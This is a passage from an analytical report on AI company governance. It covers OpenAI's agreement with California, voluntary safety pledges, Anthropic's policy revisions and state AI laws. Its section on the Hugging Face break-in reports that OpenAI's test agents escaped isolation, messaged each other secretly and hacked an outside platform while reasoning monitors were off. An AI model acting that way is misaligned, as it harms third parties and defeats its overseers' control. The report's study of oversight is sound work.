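- Clause 18 makes members of the nonprofit's strategy committee available to meet the attorney general's staff twice a year, and senior company managers available four times a year. OpenAI must also supply "timely information" about its operations. These meetings are private.
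- Clause 19 requires the nonprofit to give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a material cut in its own special rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California.

The notice gives the attorney general time to act but no veto. An attorney general who opposed a change would presumably have to seek a court order within three weeks. An incomplete notice does not count as filed. Clause 20 also lets the state hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, which removes one common reason for neglecting an old promise, the cost of enforcing it. But the nonprofit pays for experts only to review these rare transactions. The state would have to pay for its own help to check a yearly report or assess whether the committee was doing its job.

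The memorandum has no expiry date, unlike Charter's merger conditions, and under clause 27 it ends only if both parties consent. But it does not require them to announce that they are considering ending it, or to ask the public first.

### What the text leaves out

The memorandum sets no fixed penalty. If OpenAI broke a promise, the attorney general would have to prove the breach in San Francisco Superior Court and ask a judge for a remedy. For a missing yearly report, the judge would probably order OpenAI to publish it, which would cost the company almost nothing. Breaching the mission-only rule could cost far more, but neither side can estimate how much, so the company cannot weigh the penalty against the profit from an early release.

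There is also no outside monitor like Charter's compliance officer, so everything the attorney general learns under this memorandum comes from OpenAI. An attorney general who suspected the company of withholding something would have to investigate using powers from other laws.

The parties to the agreement are the attorney general and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which promised that the new company, OpenAI Group, would behave in certain ways. The company is not a party in its own right, so a suit to enforce one of its duties might have to argue that the Foundation failed to make it comply.

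The most serious gap is that the Foundation's board may give up its special shares, known as Class N. Clause 19 does not list this among the events that require notice, although it would probably count as a change of control. Without the shares, the Foundation would lose its powers under clauses 2 and 7 to appoint the company's directors and veto a new mission, a sale of major assets or the creation of new shares with votes on directors. The duty to notify the attorney general might lapse too, because it applies only before the Foundation consents to something.

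Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the others need about 90% of the remaining shares (66.7 ÷ 74). That threshold falls as the company issues new stock and dilutes the Foundation's stake. If the Foundation held 20%, the others would need about 83%.

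### The Foundation as overseer

The best evidence that the committee affects the company comes from Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk over the company's turn toward profit. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and that other models were delayed because it asked for more information before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

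A committee that can delay a product while competitors are moving quickly has real power. But the public does not know when or why the two delays happened, and the committee had much the same authority before October 2025, so one or both may predate the agreement. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee or that it rarely asks them to give up much.

OpenAI met the one-year deadline for a second nonprofit-only director with about six weeks to spare. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics at the one-year mark, called this the bare minimum, since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still served on both boards. Those nine can outvote Christiano and Kolter on any question. Still, two directors can raise objections that one might hesitate to raise alone,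 and neither has a duty to shareholders that competes with their duties to the nonprofit.

Many directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Two who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The *Report Card* adds that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the agreement, when chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras. None of this proves that a director put money ahead of the mission, and Altman was the only director who was also a manager. But clause 15 leaves the board to judge its own members' ties.

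It is also unclear who does the committee's daily work. Its members are part-time directors, and as of September 2026 Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had no chief executive, and it made its first full-time hires only in March, mostly for grants and general operations. When lawyers in the Musk trial asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization."

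The Foundation has the legal means to fix this. Clause 13 entitles it to the company's staff, technology and research free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about how much it reasonably needs. If the committee lacks staff, the most likely reason is that the Foundation has not insisted on getting them, and most of the people who would have to insist also sit on the company's board.

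Another dispute is whether OpenAI removed safety from its mission. Earlier tax filings described the mission as building AI that "safely" benefits humanity, but Ebrahim noticed that the filing OpenAI released in November 2025 omitted the word (Fortune, 2026). The *Report Card* treats the omission as a removal. Not For Private Gain, though a strict evaluator, rated OpenAI compliant on its promise to leave the mission unchanged.

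That promise concerns the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which a tax form cannot amend. Delaware's announcement of the deal also described the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. The tax form is therefore weak evidence of a breach. It may better reflect how OpenAI prefers to describe itself, and the OpenAI Foundation also uses the shorter wording on its website. If directors come to treat the shorter wording as the whole mission, clause 8 could become weaker, because it requires them to consider only the mission.

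The first yearly report should have been the main public record of the agreement's first year. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no report but expected one soon, because the restructuring had closed in late October 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December. The group had asked for the committee's budget and staff, the reasons for each delay, and OpenAI's definition of a safety decision. Clause 17 requires none of these, so OpenAI could comply with a report that left most of the group's questions unanswered.

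### The Hugging Face break-in

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in followed weeks of warning signs that someone might have reported to the committee.

Not For Private Gain assembled a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. The agents OpenAI was testing were supposed to work separately, but they had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since May 12. On June 27, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. Agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company repaired it and resumed testing on July 7. Monitoring software that reads the models' reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own agents had attacked Hugging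 Face, and realized it only after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this beforehand. Its power to halt a release would not have been enough, because the models were still in testing. Its broader authority does cover how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded better containment if it had known of the problem. But clause 10 entitles Kolter only to information that the company's board receives, so OpenAI need not give him a warning that it has not given the board.

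OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the company's investigation of the incident, which gives the committee a clear role after the harm, when the facts are easier to obtain. OpenAI has not made public what employees must report to the committee, and whether the committee can learn of the next problem in time depends on those requirements.

This was "fire alarm" oversight, in which overseers respond to outside complaints, and the complaint came from the victim. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, no outsider would have had cause to complain.

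### California's lawsuit

Bonta opened an investigation after the break-in and disclosed at the start of October that he had subpoenaed OpenAI, as Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reported. On November 16, less than thirteen months after signing the memorandum, he sued the Foundation and the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition law, which covers deceptive business practices. It also cites a law that lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers or obstructs the community at large. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control while knowingly testing dangerous ones without adequate safeguards. According to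 Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts," and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. He adds that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled yet on any of these claims.

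OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI developer has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. On the investigation, he said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office to share information and would continue to do so.

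The caption cites neither charity law nor the memorandum, which suggests that the suit is not for breach of the agreement. The complaint's opening paragraphs and the reports by Boone and by Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, don't mention the memorandum either. Later paragraphs of the complaint may still use it, for instance as evidence of what OpenAI had promised. Bonta does accuse OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, but he presents this as a reason its public statements were misleading.

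General law provides for civil penalties, which the memorandum does not, and it applies directly to the company. It also spares the attorney general from having to prove what the directors were thinking, as he might have to under clause 8. He could still rely on it after signing the memorandum because clause 28 reserves all of his rights. Without such wording, a company might argue that the state had already accepted its arrangements.

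The dispute over subpoenas bears most directly on the agreement. Clause 18, which provides for regular meetings and timely information, had been in force for just over a year. If Bonta's allegations are true, neither the meetings nor a legal demand for evidence gave him what he needed after a serious incident. Even if OpenAI cooperated, as it says, the two sides disagree about how much information is enough, and the memorandum sets no standard. An outside monitor with access to the company's records might have settled the matter without a lawsuit.

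On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems. The arrangement includes a secure workspace on OpenAI's premises, conversations with employees, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. It is closer to independent monitoring than anything in the memorandum, but OpenAI chose the assessors and designed the program, and the memorandum does not require it to continue.

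### Critics' ratings and the case for the agreement

Not For Private Gain's September 2026 report rated OpenAI on 20 commitments to the two states, before Christiano's appointment had entered its count.

| Rating | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; a committee able to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general; 21 days' notice |
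| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only safety decisions; resources for the nonprofit; an independent majority |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | Independent board committees; a second nonprofit-only director; the yearly report |

The largest group of commitments is "presumed compliant," which mostly means outsiders saw no sign of a breach and had little means of detecting one. Four of the five confirmed commitments are matters of form that anyone can look up: the headquarters, the special shares, the unchanged mission and the posting of OpenAI's charter. The fifth, the committee's power over releases, is confirmed by Kolter's testimony, which is public only because Musk sued, not because of anything in the agreement.

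The three ratings of "potentially noncompliant" are also weaker findings than they sound. Not For Private Gain inferred a possible breach of the mission-only rule from the break-in and other incidents, but directors can consider nothing except the mission and still make bad decisions. Proving a breach would require records of what the directors knew and discussed. This also makes it hard to prove a breach by a company that does put profit first, as long as its minutes refer only to the mission.

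Some of the evidence favors the agreement. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said that the concessions he secured would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets as intended and prioritized safety. A year later, the nonprofit still appointed the company's directors, no one had repealed or renegotiated a term, and OpenAI had met the one fixed deadline that outsiders could check. The agreement also compares well with the December 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would have had no role in safety and nobody with a legal duty to the public could have halted a release from inside OpenAI.

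Bonta's lawsuit is further evidence against capture, at least in his office, because an official who had grown too close to the company would hardly have accused it of endangering the public. The suit is also evidence against the prediction that enforcement fades as a deal ages, although a single dramatic incident prompted it. It is weaker evidence about the agreement itself, since Bonta could apparently have brought the same claims without it.

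The agreement preserved useful powers, but the public record does not show that it made OpenAI safer. Models from Anthropic and Meta, which have no comparable agreement with a state, also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, though Not For Private Gain described OpenAI's incident as arguably the most serious. Three companies with different models and testing methods are too few to show whether an agreement reduces such incidents.

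Surviving one year is also weak evidence that the agreement will last. An agreement with a 60% chance of being lost over a four-year term, with the risk spread evenly, would still survive its first year about 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for an agreement with a 20% chance of being lost. The first year was also probably easier than average, because the two attorneys general who had negotiated the terms were still in office and had their own reputations at stake.

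Other states cannot easily copy the agreement. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind and Anthropic claiming missions much like OpenAI's, but neither company began as a charity. An attorney general who wanted similar promises from them would need another source of leverage.

### Control after a share listing

In June 2026 OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork that would allow it to sell shares to the public, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). A listing would put more pressure on directors to protect the share price. It might also require changes to the share classes that give the Foundation its control.

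The memorandum partly protects the Foundation's powers. As long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to create most new shares that carry votes on directors, and any material reduction in the Class N rights requires 21 days' notice to the attorney general. As of September, however, OpenAI had not publicly confirmed that the Foundation would keep its powers after a listing, or that the contract giving the committee its approval right would survive. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm both in the first yearly report.

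Another coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, wants Bonta to intervene before the sale. In a 2026 letter, it asked him to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and to examine whether the Foundation's governance protects it from conflicts of interest, according to the Economic Security Project. The timing is sensible because a company preparing to list wants to avoid open disputes with the state, so Bonta may have more bargaining power before the sale than at any time since he signed the memorandum. After the sale, any correction to the structure would affect public investors who relied on it when they bought shares.

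## Scores of AI companies' voluntary pledges and safety policies

OpenAI's promises to California and Delaware are unusual because a state can enforce them. Most safety promises in the AI industry are voluntary. The evidence on how well the voluntary ones last comes from an attempt to score an early set of pledges, successive versions of the companies' safety policies, and outside reviewers the companies invite in.

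### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. For example, they promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming) and to protect model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model, from theft. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The White House attached no penalties and created no system for checking compliance.

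*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions taken from the pledge's wording, based on what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently answered every question for every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their coauthors. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. The average was 53%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%.

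| Commitment | Average score | What affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half the companies make no such models and passed automatically |
| Public reporting on models | 64% | The only commitment that required publication |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Very broad wording, such as "protecting children" |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Every company earned a point for joining one government consortium |
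| Red-teaming | 35% | Companies may test without publishing the results |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Rewards work only if outsiders know about them |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Describing defenses can help attackers |

A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so a company could keep seven of the eight commitments in full and still score zero on them. This matters most for model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and secrecy can be a sensible precaution. But at least one company gave adequate public evidence on each of the three security questions, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger. The eight companies' zeros for outside reporting are stronger evidence that a commitment was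 not kept, because a reward cannot attract reports from people who don't know about it.

The 17% figure for model weights is also uncertain, because one table in the paper gives 23%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data analysis company, which receives full marks in the table but none in the text.

High scores can mislead too. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which is also how companies advertise them. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step, even if the same company contradicted it elsewhere. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual abuse material.

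The scores cannot show that the pledge changed what companies did. That would require scores from before July 2023, or scores for similar companies that never signed. The July 2023 signers averaged 69% and the September signers 45%, but two extra months are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the pledge better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. They may have joined because they already cared more about safety or had more staff to write about it.

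President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the companies' voluntary commitments. This is only weak evidence that such pledges can survive a change of government, because companies have little reason to withdraw a pledge if no one checks whether they keep it. Wang and colleagues recommend precise wording, duties suited to each company's business, and a public report about six months after signing that explains what the company did and whether it would have done it anyway.

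### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Mistral of France, Zhipu of China and the largest American developers, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised better risk management, more accountability and more openness with outsiders. The core commitment is for each company to have its own safety framework. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that twelve companies had published one by early 2026.

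Comparing versions of a company's framework is a better test of the Seoul promise than counting frameworks, because each company writes its own and can rewrite it at any time. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has kept a public record of its revisions. The policy required Anthropic to put stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If Anthropic could not do so in time, it had to pause development and release.

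On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) attributed the decision to a combination of three circumstances. Tests, it said, could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left the company with a weak case for asking governments and competitors to act. Federal action on safety had stalled in an "anti-regulatory political climate." And one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a finding by the research organization RAND that the highest level of security against theft by governments is "currently not possible."

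Competition was also part of the reasoning. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, less careful companies could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

Another reason, described by Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold, because admitting it could have forced the company to stop work. In the terms of Laffont and Tirole's model, removing the pause reduces the gain from concealment, but it also means that much less happens when the company reports bad news.

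The February decision followed smaller changes that drew less attention. The table combines Anthropic's (2026) version history with Williams and Freund's comparison.

| Date | Change to Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Widened an escape clause, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. The first version had required an "extreme emergency." |
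| October 2024 | Lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, after Anthropic finished one round three days late |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves its stricter security standard had to stop |
| February 2026 | Dropped the pause, and introduced regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
| April 2026 | Let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |

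Two of these changes came when a requirement was close to taking effect. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first applied the standard to a model. The other change concerned a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write a detailed case that it had reduced the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that its newest model had not crossed the threshold but conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult." Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one.

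The timing shows a weakness of self-written policies. A company learns how burdensome a promise is when it is about to become binding, which is also when the company has the most reason to revise it. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic was trying to escape the duty, because a full rewrite takes longer than two weeks and the company published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model anyway.

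Critics objected to the loss of trust as much as to the loss of the pause commitment. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic has become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will cite its example to weaken their own policies. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the competition problem, Anthropic should push harder for it.

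Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the new policy fairly favorably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the escape clause had made its promise to do so conditional from the start, though Anthropic let many people believe otherwise. The company also kept its existing safeguards. It promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost was comparable, and its risk reports cover some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of limits to a commitment the company would not follow.

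That defense of Anthropic's candor is reasonable, but its implications for voluntary pledges are discouraging. If the pause was never likely, the industry's best-known safety promise restrained Anthropic less than the public thought, even while it was in force. Anthropic removed the promise without officials' help or any need to lobby, so this was neither capture nor deregulation as such. By Anthropic's own account, federal politics still played a part, because the company had expected governments to bind its competitors too, and they had not.

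### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI instead published a second document alongside its Preparedness Framework, which describes how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release and was last updated in April 2025. The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, came out in May 2026 and is designed to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under SB 53, a company can face penalties if it departs from the framework it publishes under that law.

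Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down version" of the older one. The middle column below follows its reading of the Preparedness Framework.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered in some cases, for the risk that a model evades oversight |
| Models that are too dangerous | OpenAI stops developing a model that reaches a critical capability | OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable |
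| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them to test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group | Judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient | Gives recommendations that inform the decision |

The narrower coverage of internal models is the most serious of these differences, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. But the newer framework isn't weaker in every respect. It commits OpenAI to assessing it every 12 months and publishing the reasons for material changes within 30 days. It also names the legal entities responsible for compliance in the United States and Europe, so a regulator can more easily tell whom to pursue.

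OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law. If so, the company still promises as much as before and has made part of that promise enforceable. There is some support for this claim, since OpenAI paused some of its training and testing in the summer of 2026 when Astra, then an unreleased model, approached a critical level of hacking ability.

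The same episode also shows how a framework can weaken without any change to its text. OpenAI had left the safeguards for critical models undefined, on the understanding that it would update the framework before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI then classified Astra as critical in hacking ability without updating the framework, and restarted its largest training run on August 28. It had announced ten days earlier that it would adopt new safeguards and update the framework, but as of September the text had not changed since OpenAI published it 17 months before. The framework calls for a review at least once a year.

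### Whether legal force makes companies promise less

The two OpenAI documents suggest how enforcement could backfire. Under a law like SB 53, a company largely writes the rules that the state will hold it to, so each promise it adds gives it another way to break the law.

Suppose a safety promise earns a company $3 million in goodwill, and the company expects a 10% chance of having to break it. If breaking it would cost $20 million in embarrassment, the expected cost is $2 million and the promise is worth making. If a new law adds a $15 million fine, the expected cost rises to $3.5 million and the company is better off not making the promise. It could also replace "will" with "may," exclude internal models, or move the promise to a document the law doesn't cover.

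The law would not necessarily be harmful if it led companies to make fewer promises. If companies make ten equally useful promises and keep half of them, the public gets five kept promises. If the law reduces the number to six but companies keep 90% of them, the public gets an average of 5.4. The result depends on which promises disappear, and a company would probably cut the ones it most expects to break.

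So far there is very little evidence that this happens. OpenAI and Anthropic now each keep a separate document for their legal duties (Anthropic's is called the Frontier Compliance Framework). This is consistent with the idea, but it also has an innocent explanation. Laws define risks in their own terms, and a company may want one text that follows those definitions and another that its engineers can revise as they learn. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause doesn't fit the idea well either. The decision weakened the voluntary policy, and Anthropic explained it by citing competition, testing and politics, without mentioning legal liability.

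A separate voluntary document may not do much to protect a company from lawsuits. California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in already accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies. A company that fears such suits has a reason to promise less in every document it publishes.

A proper test would compare the same companies' policies before and after a law takes effect, and compare them with the policies of developers the law does not cover. Readers who did not know the dates or the companies could count the firm duties, vague permissions and exclusions in each policy. If companies promise less when their promises are enforceable, those covered by the law should cut more commitments than the others, especially where a breach is easy to prove. Researchers would also need to check what companies do, since a company may keep doing what it no longer promises. A legislature can limit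 the problem without waiting for the results by writing the minimum duties into the law, so that a company cannot lower them by editing its policy.

### Outside review without power to compel

Outsiders have been able to check Anthropic's risk reports. The main reviewer is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic invited this scrutiny even though its policy did not yet require outside review of its models when the reports began.

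Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that it did not adequately support this claim.

In October a second review examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look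 weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues based that review entirely on Anthropic's internal report and did not investigate for themselves. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. It suggested small changes, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting the criticism appear, but readers would never have learned of the review if the company had vetoed it.

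On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company had recently signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a newer pledge by AI companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

METR published its first results under the new arrangement on November 5. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

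METR had better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the public did not see more as a result. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the purpose as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed which important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than a secret veto, but readers must take more on trust than they did in October, when the reviewers saw less and Anthropic removed nothing from what they wrote.

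This arrangement partly solves the detection problem. METR can find weaknesses that no outsider would see from published documents, and it has little reason to hide them as long as its reputation depends on candor. But Anthropic faces no penalty when METR finds a weakness. METR cannot demand a document that Anthropic withholds, order a fix or delay a model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no stake in Anthropic and appoint some of its directors, must now approve the reviewers, which should make it harder for managers to replace a critical reviewer with a friendlier one. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would have no legal right to continue.

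## AI rules that governments withdrew, delayed or kept

Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it chooses. A government can compel a company to report on its models and fine it for refusing, but a later government may drop the requirement. From January 2025 the Trump administration tried to remove burdens on AI developers, and its targets included an executive order, a consent order and state statutes. What happened to each gives some idea of how much protection its legal form offers. This section also covers a statute from the European Union, which faced its own pressure to lighten rules for business.

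### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's October 2023 order mostly instructed federal agencies, but it also required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of red-teaming. This requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense.

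In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made these reports quarterly. It had not finished the regulation when Biden left office, so the reporting duty probably lost its best chance of lasting. To repeal a finished regulation, an agency normally has to propose the repeal, take public comments and give reasons that a court can review. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement directing agencies to find and undo earlier actions that conflicted with his policy.

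The reports were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the public lost. But the threshold of 10²⁶ operations survives in California and New York, which both use it to decide which models their own laws cover.

### The order against Rytr

The FTC's ban on Rytr's review-writing service lasted a year of its intended 20. In the *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners argued that they have broad discretion to decide what serves the public interest, and that reopening an order requires no stronger showing than issuing it did. They still had to weigh the need for a change against the need to keep the order, but new commissioners can reweigh those needs even if the facts haven't changed.

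The FTC must normally explain to a company any proposed change to its order and give it 30 days to object. Rytr agreed to be released from its order and waived these steps. The procedure protects companies from harsher terms, so it does little for the public when the company and the agency both want an order to end.

The commissioners argued that the original complaint did not describe a violation. The FTC had accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive people. According to the commissioners, courts and the agency had accepted that theory in three situations: when a supplier provides deceptive marketing material, when its product is inherently deceptive, and when it knows or should know that a customer will use the product to break the law. They found that the complaint fit none of them. It alleged that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but not that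 anyone had published a false one. The FTC had also accused Rytr of unfairness, which requires a likely and substantial injury to consumers, and the commissioners found no facts in the complaint to support that charge either.

The earlier majority also had an argument. Its complaint alleged, according to Inside Privacy, that the tool invented specific details unrelated to anything the user had typed, and that its only likely use was to produce fake reviews. But the lack of any published fake review was a weakness. No judge decided who was right, because Rytr settled in 2024 and consented again in 2025. A settlement spares an agency from proving its allegations, but it also makes it easier for the agency's next leaders to dismiss them.

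The five-seat FTC approved the order in December 2024 by a vote of 3 to 2 and reversed it a year later by a vote of 2 to 0. Trump had removed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025, so no supporter of the original order was left to vote or write a dissent.

The commission had unanimously approved another order from the same group of AI cases, against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer." The commissioners who released Rytr cited the DoNotPay order as an example of enforcement they intended to continue. Support from both parties at the start may protect a consent order better than its 20-year term does, though two orders are only weak evidence.

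The White House started the review, and the FTC's order doesn't mention Rytr campaigning for release. On that record, this was deregulation, and there is little evidence of capture.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a different AI safety bill, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

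New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. The table draws on the California statute, Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
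|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Large companies, with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Register with the state and publish a safety framework |
| All developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Publish reports on new models, report critical safety incidents | The same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
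| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state office for registration and incident reports |

The fines are small for companies of this size. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would pay at most 0.005% of that revenue for one violation in California. Repeated violations could bring the total to several million dollars, still far less than a delayed release might cost.

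The threshold of 10²⁶ operations could also weaken both laws without any repeal. If companies learn to train dangerous models with computing below the threshold, neither law will cover those models.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* defends this light approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up.

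RAISE was stronger when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. That version set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendments cut the fines by 90%, dropped the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. They also created the new oversight office, which gives New York a permanent staff to monitor companies.

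That staff is still small. The office hired its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, so outsiders will have trouble checking whether the office acts on them.

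### The first tests of SB 53

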